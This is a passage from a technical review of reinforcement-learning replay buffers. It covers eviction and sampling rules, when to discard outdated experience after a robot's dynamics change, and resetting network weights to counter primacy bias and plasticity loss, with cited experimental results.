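Reservoir sampling divides storage in proportion to the time spent in each situation, which works poorly if the robot spent ten minutes on a dangerous staircase and a month in a corridor. Isele and Cosgun tested this by training the car on 2,000 right turns and then 25,000 six-lane crossings. Right turns made up about 7% of all experience, so they would also make up about 7% of a reservoir. The coverage rule kept more of them, and the network retained the right turn better. The two rules did about equally well on the crossing.

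However, coverage depends on a sensible measure of distance. Isele and Cosgun suspect that a poor measure explains coverage's weaker result on the digits. For the robot, a distance that adds up differences in joint angle and speed would mostly reflect whichever quantity has the larger values. The rule also favours outliers, which helps if they are rare falls that the agent should remember but wastes storage if they are sensor faults.

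### Admitting only high-reward items

Some buffers combine reward with diversity. *Action Abstractions for Amortized Sampling* (Boussif, Ezzine and colleagues, 2024) trains agents that build objects step by step, such as RNA sequences assembled one letter at a time, and receive a reward for the finished object. Once the buffer is full, it accepts a new object only if the object's reward is at least as high as the lowest stored reward.

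The buffer then compares each accepted object with its closest match in storage. If the two differ by more than a set distance, the new object is added. Otherwise, it replaces the stored one only if its reward is higher. Finally, the buffer sorts its contents by reward and drops the lowest-ranked objects that exceed its capacity. For RNA sequences of 14 letters, the set distance is 3, so a new sequence that differs from its closest match in three letters or fewer needs a higher reward to replace it. Without this check, thousands of near-copies of one good sequence could fill all 10,000 places.

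The lowest stored reward never falls, so new episodes need higher rewards to be stored as the agent improves. This assumes that an episode that once earned a high reward remains a good example. The assumption makes sense in these tasks, where the same sequence of actions always builds the same object and the training data include the complete construction. But a walking robot may earn a high reward once because of a lucky bounce, and the buffer would keep that episode until enough better ones replaced it. An episode given too high a reward by mistake would also stay until then.

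If the rule fails, the buffer stops accepting new objects while the agent keeps producing variations on the old ones. The share of objects accepted and the average distance between stored objects are therefore worth tracking together. Boussif and colleagues drew 55% of their off-policy training samples from this buffer, but their experiments compare ways of joining actions into longer ones and do not isolate the buffer's effect.

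### CLEAR: a reservoir mixed with new data

If a reservoir holds too little recent data, the designer can supply recent data separately. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) does this with a method called CLEAR, which usually draws half of each training batch from new experience and half from a reservoir. CLEAR doesn't require information about which task the agent is working on or when the task changes.

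CLEAR trains its policy with a policy gradient, so it corrects old data with capped importance ratios. It also adds two penalties on replayed data, known as behavioural cloning because they train the network to imitate its earlier self. One penalises changes in the value estimate since the recording. The other penalises changes in the action probabilities:

Σ μ(a|s) log [μ(a|s) / π(a|s)]

Here μ is the old policy, π is the current one, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose the old policy turned left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If the current policy has drifted to 0.5 for each, the penalty is 0.37. If it now turns left only 1% of the time, the penalty is 3.8. The penalty is therefore small for a moderate shift in probabilities but large when the current policy almost never takes an action the old one favored. The penalty on the probabilities has a weight of 0.01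 and the penalty on the values has a weight of 0.005, compared with 1 for the policy gradient. Computing both penalties requires the buffer to store the old network's outputs along with each step.

Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in a 3D maze environment, cycling through the tasks repeatedly. The table shows the average reward over all of training.

| Training method | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
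|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks at the same time | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In sequence, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| In sequence, CLEAR with 50% replay | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR with 50% replay, no cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with 25% replay | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
| CLEAR with 100% replay | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

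Without replay, the agents earned 55% to 62% as much as the separate networks. With CLEAR they earned 91% to 107%, or 84% to 98% without its cloning penalties, so replay accounts for most of the gain. These averages reflect both forgetting and speed of learning. The learning curves show forgetting more directly. Without replay, performance on a task dropped as soon as training switched to another, while with CLEAR it dropped little, if at all.

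The last row shows the reservoir's weakness. Agents that trained only on replayed data resisted forgetting very well but did poorly on keys and doors. Rolnick and colleagues also inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle. Agents trained on the half-and-half mix learned it equally well whenever it came, but those trained on replay alone did markedly worse the later it came, because the new task made up a smaller share of the buffer.

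In a run of 900 million frames, cutting the reservoir from 450 million frames to 5 million barely changed average rewards, though the curves showed some forgetting. The smaller reservoir held about one in every 180 frames of the run. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR slightly outperformed Progress & Compress and clearly outperformed Elastic Weight Consolidation. The latter two methods protect weights that mattered for earlier tasks and need to know when the task changes.

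None of these experiments included a buffer of the same size that discards the oldest experiences first. They show that replaying a sample of the whole past prevents most forgetting, but Isele and Cosgun's smaller tests are better evidence that the eviction rule matters.

### Endpoint Replay: compressing a recent history

In July 2026, Panahi and colleagues found that reservoir sampling did much worse on a single task. They were testing Endpoint Replay, their method of compressing older transitions into a chain of longer ones. They attribute the result to gaps between the sampled transitions, which leave the values of many next states uncorrected. CLEAR largely avoids such gaps by storing whole stretches of consecutive steps.

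Endpoint Replay aims to imitate a buffer of a million transitions with a tenth of the storage. It keeps the newest 10,000 transitions unchanged and up to 90,000 long ones, each spanning ten steps. Together they cover about 910,000 steps. Each batch of 32 contains 28 recent transitions and 4 long ones. Because the long transitions make up a small share of each batch, each is used about as many times as it would have been in a large buffer.

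For a long transition, the target uses the value of the action the agent actually took at the end, rather than the maximum over all actions, because the next link in the chain trains that value. The loss gives a weight of 0.7 to targets above the current estimate and 0.3 to those below, to offset the pessimistic bias of old multi-step rewards. Suppose the same state and action led to targets of 2 and 6 equally often. An ordinary squared loss would give an estimate of 4, while this one gives 4.8. If the old gait earned 2 because it stumbled needlessly, 4.8 is closer to what the robot can now achieve, but it is too high if the difference between the targets was pure chance.

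For that reason, Panahi and colleagues consider the current version unsuitable for highly random environments. They prove that it leads to the best policy if the environment has no randomness and the policy's improvement meets certain conditions, which common exploration rules do not always satisfy.

In one experiment, agents trained on Pinball with 10,000 stored transitions had their buffer swapped for one of 1,000. Performance dipped at first with every replacement buffer. The agents with Endpoint Replay recovered, while those with a reservoir or with every tenth transition settled on a worse policy. The every-tenth buffer shows that gaps between stored transitions do harm even when the data are no older than those in the chain.

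On 12 Atari games, with ten runs per game, Endpoint Replay with 100,000 places did better than the million-transition buffer on six games, equally well on one and slightly worse on five. With 20,000 places, it fell somewhat short overall and did at least as well on only five games, so the paper's claim of a match with 50 times less storage is slightly overstated. That version covers about 110,000 steps instead of 910,000, which may explain part of the shortfall. The reservoir did worse than Endpoint Replay at both sizes, and at 20,000 places it also did worse than an ordinary oldest-first buffer.

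In tests that removed parts of the method, with 100,000 places in storage, the full method beat a version with unlinked single steps in 109 of 120 paired runs and a version with an ordinary loss in 79. Using the recorded action made no clear difference, as runs with it beat runs without it in 67 of 120 pairs.

Endpoint Replay is based on the same assumption as the buffer it imitates, that only the recent past matters. It covers a longer period with the same storage, but older experience, such as the stairs, is still lost eventually, so it does not replace a reservoir for an agent that moves between tasks. Compression also discards the intermediate actions. If the designer later adds a penalty for high torque, a script can correct the reward of a single transition but not a ten-step total, because the torques are gone. Value estimates that stay above the returns the agent actually earns are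 a warning sign specific to this method, since the lopsided loss pushes the estimates upward.

### Keeping an item but rarely using it

An eviction rule decides whether a transition is available at all. A sampling rule decides how often the algorithm trains on the transitions it still has. Prioritised replay, which Schaul and colleagues published in 2016, is a sampling rule. In its basic form, the probability of drawing transition i is

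P(i) = |δᵢ|^α / Σ |δₖ|^α

where δ is the TD error from the last time the algorithm trained on the transition, and α sets how strongly the errors count. At α = 0 all transitions are equally likely. At α = 1 a transition with twice the error is twice as likely.

Rarely drawing a transition can have nearly the same effect on the network as deleting it. With DQN's settings, uniform sampling uses each transition about eight times before it is discarded. Under prioritized sampling with α = 1, a transition whose error is a hundredth of the average would be drawn about 0.08 times over the same period, so it would most likely be discarded without being used again. Its recorded error may also be badly out of date, because the algorithm updates that error only when it draws the transition. The network might have completely forgotten how to handle stairs while the stair transitions still have low recorded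 errors.

Rare sampling can be undone while the stair recordings are still in the buffer. An engineer can recompute their errors or return to uniform sampling, and the network can relearn from them. If they have been deleted, the robot has to climb stairs again to replace them. A high priority does not protect a transition from eviction. An oldest-first buffer deletes even the robot's only successful climb once it is the oldest data, however often the algorithm sampled it.

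Replaying high-error transitions does not always help, either. *Experience Replay Optimization* compared sampling rules on eight continuous control tasks. The version of prioritised replay described above improved results very slightly on five tasks, and a version based on the rank of the error did worse than uniform sampling on four, possibly because large errors often come from transitions far from anything the current policy does.

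The paper's proposed method learns its sampling rule. A small network takes each transition's reward, TD error and current time step as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the transition joins a subset used for training. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts the network to make similar selections more likely if the agent's average reward over the last 100 episodes has gone up, and less likely if it has gone down.

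The learned rule did better than uniform and prioritised sampling on most of the eight tasks, with five runs on each. In one run on a simulated running robot, it preferred recent transitions with errors even lower than those of uniformly sampled transitions. Prioritised replay instead favours transitions with high errors, but one run is not enough to establish how general the learned rule's preference is.

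Like prioritised replay, the learned rule updates a transition's score only when it uses that transition. Transitions with very low scores may therefore never be drawn again, and they take up space without helping the agent. An engineer can detect this by counting the transitions that leave the buffer without ever being used, and breaking the count down by task or age. If most of them come from stairs, the buffer's contents overstate how much the agent trains on stairs. Drawing a fixed part of each batch uniformly would bring those recordings back into training.

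## Deciding what to discard after the environment changes

The stair recordings were worth protecting because stairs have not changed. If the robot's knee motor loses half its strength, its older recordings no longer match its body, and a buffer that mixes them with new ones trains the network to predict results between the two. Deleting the old recordings removes the contradiction but also discards most of the robot's data, which the engineer may want back once someone repairs the motor.

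In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested when deleting stored experience helps. They studied model-based agents, which learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. One of these, DreamerV3, trains its policy entirely on rollouts generated by its world model. Environment mismatch is especially harmful to such agents because the world model learns to predict the recorded next states, and the policy then adapts to the world model's errors.

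### The size of the change and the age of the data

Yang and colleagues argue that the decision about what to discard depends on the size of the change and on how well a transition's age separates outdated data from current data. The size of the change could be, for example, the fraction of its gain that a motor has lost, where gain is how strongly the motor responds to a command. They measure how well age separates the data with the age-staleness AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen outdated transition is older than a randomly chosen current one, with ties counting as half. "Stale" here means that a transition no longer matches the environment, not that an older policy collected it.

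After a permanent knee failure, every outdated transition is older than every valid one, so the AUC is 1. Suppose instead that the knee is fine and the robot walks unloaded for an hour, carries a heavy parcel for an hour, and then walks unloaded for another hour. At the end, the outdated transitions are those from the second hour, which are older than the third hour's data but newer than the first hour's. The AUC is therefore 0.5, and deleting the oldest data first would remove valid transitions before outdated ones.

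### When forgetting pays in a simple model

A simplified problem shows how the two quantities interact. Suppose the agent has to estimate a single number, such as the knee's current strength, by averaging measurements with noise variance σ². The buffer holds N measurements. A fraction ρ of them date from before the change, when the true value differed by M. Their average is therefore off by ρM, plus random error with variance σ²/N, which gives an expected squared error of

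ρ²M² + σ²/N

If the agent uses only the newest w measurements, of which a fraction ρ_w are outdated, the error is

ρ_w²M² + σ²/w

A smaller window usually reduces the bias in the first term and always increases the variance in the second. The two errors are equal when (ρ² − ρ_w²)M² = σ²(1/w − 1/N), so as long as ρ is larger than ρ_w, the threshold is

M* = σ√[(1/w − 1/N)/(ρ² − ρ_w²)]

Forgetting helps if the change is larger than M*. Suppose a buffer holds 50,000 measurements (N = 50,000), of which the newest 10,000 are all current and the other 40,000 are all outdated. If the window keeps only the newest 10,000 (w = 10,000), the outdated fraction is ρ = 0.8 in the full buffer and ρ_w = 0 in the window, so M* = σ√(0.00008/0.64), or about 0.011σ. A change of about 1% of the noise in a single measurement would therefore justify ignoring four-fifths of the data. If old conditions keep returning,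 the window also contains outdated data, and M* grows without limit as ρ_w approaches ρ.

Even in this model, the best response is to give the old data less weight instead of deleting it. With n_old outdated and n_new current measurements, the ideal weight on the old average is

β* = (σ²/n_new) / (M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new)

For the same buffer, β* is 0.8 if nothing has changed, 0.4 if the change equals M*, and about 0.01 if the change is 0.1σ.

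The threshold does not reliably predict how large a change must be in practice before forgetting helps. In the experiments below, forgetting still did harm after a motor had lost 40% of its gain. That loss can't be compared with the threshold, which is in units of σ, because nobody has measured σ for a world model. The formula also assumes that measurements are independent, but neighbouring steps of a walk are nearly identical. In these experiments, 10,000 transitions make up about 20 episodes. If each episode counted as one measurement, w would be 20, N would be 100, and the threshold would rise to 0.25σ.

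A world model also has to learn a whole function, and old data covers falls and postures that the last 20 episodes may not contain. Much of that data stays roughly accurate after a moderate change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out neural networks, policy updates and the shifting mix of data, and use it only to show the direction of the trade-off. Forgetting is more useful after larger changes and more harmful when the window is small or conditions recur.

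### Returns on a simulated walker

Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments with DreamerV3 on Walker, a simulated two-legged body. For each of five random seeds, they trained an agent and started every replay strategy from the same checkpoint. Each run continued for 130,000 frames. The environment changed after 40,000 frames, and the score is the average return over the remaining 90,000. One strategy trained on the full history, and another trained on only the newest 10,000 transitions.

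They also tested two compromises. Graded replay keeps everything but draws a transition less often if the current world model predicts it badly. A WMAR-style buffer, described below, combines recent data with a sample of the whole past.

| Change | Age-staleness AUC | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Graded | WMAR-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently at half gain | 1.00 | 177 ± 21 | 323 ± 30 | 163 ± 13 | 387 ± 27 |
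| One motor permanently dead | 1.00 | 232 ± 40 | 404 ± 34 | 246 ± 48 | 418 ± 28 |
| Gain alternates between full and half | 0.54 | 481 ± 17 | 290 ± 19 | 464 ± 11 | 484 ± 24 |
| None | undefined | 936 ± 3 | 735 ± 27 | 936 ± 4 | 816 ± 22 |

Forgetting raised the return by roughly three-quarters after either permanent change. It lowered the return by about 190 points when the old dynamics kept returning, and by about 200 when nothing changed. These agents used the window from the start of each run, so they were already earning lower returns before any change.

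The recurring test was particularly unfavorable to a window of 10,000 transitions. The gain switched every 20,000 frames, and DreamerV3 records one transition for every two frames, so the window covered exactly the time between switches. Each time the old dynamics returned, the window contained almost only data from the other condition. Doubling the window to 20,000 transitions reduced the loss at every switching rate that Yang and colleagues tried.

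As switching became more frequent, the average AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.53, and forgetting went from a gain of 146 points to a loss of 287. Its effect was close to zero at an AUC of 0.87. Faster switching also gives the agent less time in each condition, so the lower AUC may not be responsible for the whole trend.

The size of a permanent change mattered too. Forgetting hurt when the motors kept 90% or 70% of their gain. In a second set of runs, forgetting lowered the score by 154 points at 60% and raised it by 68 at 50%. At 30% the walker could hardly move under any strategy. The crossover between 60% and 50% is specific to this body, algorithm and window.

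### Clearing the buffer once

The newest 10,000 transitions differ from the full history in both age and number. To separate the effects of these differences, Yang and colleagues tested a reservoir of 10,000 transitions drawn from the whole history. They also tried emptying the buffer once, at the first change, and letting it refill. These runs started from newly trained checkpoints.

| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Reservoir of 10,000 | Cleared once |
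|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent half gain | 220 ± 21 | 288 ± 22 | 128 ± 14 | 425 ± 66 |
| Alternating gain | 487 ± 19 | 287 ± 12 | 249 ± 14 | 312 ± 38 |

The reservoir did worse than the full history in both conditions, so a small buffer does not help by itself. After the permanent change, clearing the buffer once did much better than the moving window, probably because the window keeps deleting valid data for the rest of the run. A cleared buffer keeps everything the agent records from then on and could hold about 45,000 current transitions by the end. However, clearing once still lost 175 points when the old dynamics returned.

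The benefit of the moving window also varied a good deal, from 146 points with the first checkpoints to 68 with the new ones.

### Results on other bodies and algorithms

On Cheetah, a simulated running body, forgetting raised the score by 184 points after motor damage but lowered it by 126 when the change recurred. With TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, forgetting lowered the score by a similar 123 points under recurrence but raised it by only 8 ± 15 after damage, with three of five seeds improving. TD-MPC2 still scored near 800 after the damage while training on its full history, so there was much less to recover.

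Two further tests used changes from the Real-World RL benchmark, whose tasks imitate problems of physical systems. Forgetting lowered the score by 222 points when joint damping rose and fell in a cycle. When friction drifted steadily downwards, forgetting raised the score by 94 ± 58 points, which is too uncertain to count as a benefit. There is therefore stronger evidence that forgetting does harm when old conditions return than that it helps when they don't.

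### Detecting a change from the agent's own data

A simulator can label each transition with the dynamics that produced it. On a physical robot, the engineer has to infer the change. The world model offers one signal, because its prediction error jumps when the body starts to behave differently. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, a companion paper to the replay study, monitors this error with CUSUM, a running total that ignores isolated bad readings:

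S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the current error exceeds its recent average, and the alarm goes off when S passes 8. Ordinary readings of z are near zero and keep S at or near zero. If z jumps to 2.5 and stays there, S grows by 2 per reading and passes 8 on the fifth, which takes 500 frames at one reading every 100 frames. In three runs with doubled gravity, the alarm went off 200 to 1,000 frames after the change and never before it. Because the recent average moves with the agent's learning, slow improvement does not set off the alarm, but slow wear in a joint may also go undetected.

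Detecting changes faster means accepting more false alarms. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) uses a result for the CUSUM change-detection test in which the worst expected delay is about |log α| / D, where α is the false alarm rate per step and D measures how different the new dynamics are from the old (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay is about 18 steps for D = 0.5 and 184 for D = 0.05. After an alarm, the paper's agent chooses among its stored models and policies, or starts a new one if none fits.

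Knowing that the environment has changed is not enough to decide what to delete. In Yang's companion paper, after gravity rose by half, an agent that kept its full history recovered to a return of about 900, while one that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. After gravity doubled, discarding old data worked better. It also did better at first than reinitialising the part of the world model that predicts dynamics: 323 against 171 over the first 30,000 frames, though the two were about level later. All of these runs started from the same checkpoint.

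### The selector that was right in 19 of 24 cases

Yang and colleagues tried to make the whole decision from recorded commands and joint speeds. For each joint and episode they computed

K = Σ(v′ − v)a / Σa²

where a is the command and v and v′ are the joint's speeds before and after it. K is the slope of the line that relates commands to changes in speed. If a command of 0.5 usually adds 1 to the speed, K is 2, and if the motor then loses half its strength, K drops to about 1. The estimated size of the change is 1 − K_new/K_old, here 0.5.

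An algorithm then split each history into segments with similar values of K and marked as outdated any segment that differed clearly from the last segment. This gave an estimated AUC, and the selector discarded old data only if that AUC was at least 0.87 and the size was at least 0.40.

The method chose the better strategy in 19 of 24 saved histories. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rule that never discarded anything might have scored about as well. Keeping the full history did better on average after the 40% loss of gain and generally under recurrence. The thresholds and the 24 histories also both came from experiments on Walker, and the method finds the segments only after the run is complete.

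The selector detected the permanent halving of gain within one episode in all five runs, but chose to discard in only three. In one of the other two, its estimates of AUC (0.72) and size (0.36) were both below threshold. In the other, the estimated size (0.43) passed but the estimated AUC (0.47) did not. Some correct decisions under recurrence were also lucky. The selector missed later switches and kept the data only because it underestimated the size. K can drift when the policy changes its gait, even if the motors are fine.

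### Removing only the data that the change contradicts

A changed motor affects the robot everywhere, but many changes are local. If someone polishes one corridor floor, the recordings of every other corridor remain correct. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a buffer for such cases. When a new transition arrives, the buffer finds the stored ones that start from similar states. If there are more than a set number of them, it deletes the oldest. As the robot walks on the polished floor, new recordings therefore replace the old ones of that floor, and the rest stay in the buffer.

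The buffer measures the similarity between states with a small network. At the start of training, the network learns from random behaviour to place states close together if a single action leads from one to the other. The measure then stays fixed.

In tests of local forgetting, an agent first learned about two goals. The experimenters then changed the reward at one goal and let the agent practise only near it. In a simulated arm task, the new reward was 1. An agent with a large oldest-first buffer still predicted about 2.5 because old transitions outnumbered new ones. An agent with a small oldest-first buffer predicted 1 but had forgotten the reward at the other goal. With local forgetting, the agent learned the new reward and remembered the unchanged one. On a hill-climbing task, the local-forgetting buffer held about 30,000 transitions, compared with 4.5 million in the best oldest-first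 buffer.

These experiments changed only rewards. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that if the dynamics change, the similarity measure has to change too, since states that were one step apart may no longer be. If a robot's knee weakens, there is also the problem that the buffer removes an outdated transition only after the robot returns to a similar state, so outdated transitions from rarely visited states stay in the buffer for a long time.

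### Keeping a diverse past alongside recent data

In *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024; a different Yang) avoid the choice by splitting the storage. Their method, WMAR, gives DreamerV3 the same mix as CLEAR, with recent data in one half and a long-term reservoir in the other. Each half holds 262,000 observations in stretches of 512 steps, and the agent trains equally on both. On four Atari games in sequence, WMAR's normalised score on earlier games fell by 0.07, where 1 is the score from training on that game alone. The score of DreamerV3 with an ordinary buffer of the same total size fell by 0.67, but it often learned new games faster.

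In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six games and had the agent play the sequence twice. By the time each game returned, the agent with the split buffer had lost about a tenth as much performance as the one with the ordinary buffer. Giving the long-term store a quarter, half or three-quarters of the space made little difference compared with the variation between runs.

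In Atari, the picture on the screen identifies the game, so recordings of one game do not conflict with recordings of another. But a loaded and an unloaded robot can be in the same visible state and respond differently to the same torque. The Walker results are therefore the more relevant test for a changed body. The WMAR-style split buffer had the highest average return there in all three conditions with a change, although its lead was negligible under recurrence, and it lost 120 points when nothing changed. On Cheetah, it gained 111 points after damage, compared with 184 for strict forgetting, but lost 42 points under recurrence, compared with 126. For an engineer who cannot tell whether a change will last, the split buffer looks like the safest of these options.

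### Giving old data less influence

Graded replay is closer to the ideal weighting in the simple model, but on Walker it did no better than the full history after permanent changes. A high prediction error alone did not identify outdated data well enough. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, instead estimate how much the change altered the value of each recorded state and action. A classifier first looks for a change by trying to tell recent reward sequences from slightly earlier ones. Each older transition then gets the priority

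2 / (1 + e^|Δ|)

where Δ is the change in its estimated value. An unaffected transition has priority 1, and one whose value moved by 2 has priority 0.24.

On a running task with altered friction and damping, the method scored 9,856 after the largest change, compared with 8,044 for the next best sampling rule. With no change, it scored about the same as the others. None of the other rules deleted old data, so the comparison does not show whether giving old data lower priority works better than deleting it. Rewards are also an indirect signal of a change in the environment, since they can shift because the policy has changed.

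Gradual wear offers no single moment at which to delete or reweight anything. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, leave the buffer alone and let the value estimates fade. At each update, the algorithm picks random states and moves their values a small step towards a neutral baseline:

Q ← (1 − η)Q + ηb

With η = 0.01 and b = 0, an estimate of 5 that the agent never refreshes falls to about 1.8 after 100 such steps. States that the agent still visits keep their values because new data restores them. The method addresses outdated knowledge already in the weights. It improved DQN and SAC on all six changing tasks, but PPO, which keeps no old transitions, had the highest average return on three of them. The method needs a way to generate plausible random states, which is easy for joint angles but hard for camera images.

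### Policies that infer the current dynamics

Old and new transitions contradict each other only if the network's input doesn't identify the conditions that produced them. If the input includes the robot's load, a transition recorded with a 5 kg parcel is still a correct example of walking with that load after the parcel comes off, so there is no reason to delete it.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) combines a base walking policy with an adaptation module. Both were trained in simulation and ran on a real four-legged robot without further training. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses a module that explicitly estimates the robot's joint limits and body mass from the last 20 steps of commands and sensor readings, then passes those estimates to the policy. The module identified a change within 0.4 seconds. A 15.7 kg robot using this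 system kept walking with a 5 kg payload, and also with one leg locked, where controllers without adaptation failed.

The module learned from 147 million recorded steps covering 36 combinations of joint limits and mass. Deleting the data for any one combination would have made it worse. However, someone has to anticipate the kind of change. A system trained on different masses and joint limits has no input for a cracked foot, for example, so the robot would again need new data and a decision about whether to keep the old data.

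### A procedure for a changed robot

The evidence supports a cautious order of work, although nobody has tested the whole sequence on a physical robot.

1. Record the conditions with every transition from the first day, including the load, the floor, the battery level and any repairs. These labels make it possible later to exclude one condition without guessing from age.
2. Monitor the world model's prediction error with a test such as CUSUM. For slow wear, also compare this week's readings with those of a month ago.
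3. When the alarm goes off, have the robot repeat a short fixed routine and compute K for each joint. The commands are the same every time, so a new gait cannot be the cause of a difference. A faulty sensor still can, and it is worth ruling out before touching the buffer.
4. Find the physical cause and ask whether it will reverse. Worn gears stay worn, while loads come off and temperatures go up and down. The AUC can't answer this. During the robot's first hour with a parcel it is 1, exactly as it is after a permanent failure, and it falls only once the old conditions have already returned.
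5. Copy the old transitions to an archive and check that the copy loads. At 100 numbers per transition and four bytes per number, a million transitions take 400 megabytes, far less than it would cost to walk the robot through them again.
6. Collect varied data under the new conditions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* gives an idea of the amount. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a legged robot whose learned dynamics model adapted to a 15 kg payload, and separately to an oiled floor, from about 30 minutes of walking each, gathered with 20 different policies. The adapted controller succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil, where the original failed every time.
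7. Train two copies of the agent from the same checkpoint, one on all the data and one on the new data only, and compare them on the robot. If the change is large and permanent, exclude the old data once and let the buffer grow again. If it may reverse, or the comparison is unclear, use a split buffer.
8. Test the robot again under the old conditions whenever they return. If it has got worse at them, reload the matching part of the archive.

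If the engineer keeps too much old experience, the world model's error on the newest transitions stays high no matter how long training continues, and the model predicts more reward in imagined rollouts than the robot earns. Discarding too much leaves the error on recent data low, but the robot fails in situations that the last few episodes did not include.

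## Resetting a learned policy to restore exploration

A robot can stop improving even when its motors, reward and stored experience are all sound. Suppose it has shuffled for a month and further training hardly changes its gait, although its buffer contains a few lucky good strides. The engineer can reset the network and let it relearn from the buffer. The robot temporarily loses its current gait, so the engineer should have good reason to expect a better one afterwards.

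### Reasons to throw away trained weights

One reason is that the network has trained too much on its earliest data. If a buffer keeps everything and the algorithm draws one transition per step uniformly, its chance of drawing a particular stored transition at step k is 1/k. By step T, it has drawn transition number t about

ln(T/t)

times. After a million steps, that makes 6.9 draws for transition 1,000 and 0.7 for transition 500,000. Larger batches and higher replay ratios multiply both numbers. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term primacy bias for an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages later learning. The damage compounds, since a poor policy also collects poor data.

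A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to fit new targets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms, which do not always occur together: units that stop responding, weights that keep growing, and internal features that collapse into fewer dimensions. In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025) consider the underlying cause unknown because each proposed symptom has counterexamples.

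Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity directly. They shift each of the network's outputs by a random amount between −1 and 1, train the network towards the shifted values for a fixed number of steps, and record the fraction of the error that training removes. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, plasticity is 0.8.

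The exploration argument for a reset is that new weights would make a shuffling robot gather more varied data. Overfitting and lost plasticity limit what an agent can learn from the data it has, while poor exploration limits what data it collects. A reset could fix the agent's ability to learn without fixing its exploration, or the reverse.

### Overtraining on 100 transitions

Nikishin and colleagues tested the effect of early data by exaggerating it. They trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged body run. After the first 100 transitions, they made 100,000 updates on those transitions alone, then returned to normal training at one update per step. The agent still had not recovered after nearly a million new transitions. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not help at any of the 11 strengths they tried.

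A second experiment on the same task was closer to ordinary practice. SAC made nine updates per step and performed poorly. When an agent with fresh weights started from the failing agent's buffer, its returns rose quickly towards the best achievable level, so the failing agent had collected data good enough to learn from.

### Which layers to reset, and the gains

Their remedy is to reinitialise the last layers of the network at regular intervals, keep the replay buffer, and continue training. They applied it to SAC and to two agents that learn from images, SPR (which builds on Rainbow) and DrQ (which learns control tasks).

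| Agent and benchmark | What they reset | Interval (steps) | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games, 100,000 steps each | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, 10 control tasks, numerical readings | All layers | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, 19 control tasks, images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. On Atari, a score of 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. On the control tasks, the maximum is 1,000. The gains are 26%, 31% and 34%. Each score uses the best replay ratio and n-step length for that agent, chosen separately with and without resets.

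Results at fixed replay ratios show where the benefit comes from. For SAC with one-step targets, the scores were:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With one update per step, resets appeared to lower the score, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score. Much of the gain therefore comes from making high replay ratios (many updates per step) usable, which lets the agent learn more from the same amount of experience.

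On a running task where SAC already did well, performance recovered within a few thousand steps of each reset. This depended on keeping the buffer; when Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. If recovery took 5,000 steps, a robot that takes 50 steps a second would perform poorly for only 100 seconds. But the agents that recovered this fast were making 32 updates per step, or 160,000 over those 5,000 steps, and a robot's computer may not keep up.

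### Diverging values as a rival explanation

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the overtraining experiment and explained the result differently. They collected 1,000 transitions on a simple task in which a finger spins an object, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before continuing normally. The value estimates grew drastically, even for states and actions in the buffer. An overfitted network would estimate those values accurately, so Hussing and colleagues argue that the network had failed to fit its data. The agents could still learn afterwards, but more overtraining delayed them longer. The easier task and larger starting sample may explain why they recovered when the four-legged agent did not.

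The values probably diverge through a feedback loop that starts when the network overestimates an action the agent has never tried. The overestimate raises the target, the next update raises the estimates further, and the optimizer's running averages speed up the increase. The values diverged much less when the experimenters pushed the policy towards recorded actions.

Their remedy changes the value network. It divides the features φ from the last hidden layer by their length:

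Q(s, a) = w · φ/‖φ‖

A network that scales its feature vector to length 1 turns both (3, 4) and (300, 400) into (0.6, 0.8), so only the final weights w can make the value large. Across 15 control tasks, this network with 8 updates per step did about as well as a standard network with resets and 32 updates per step.

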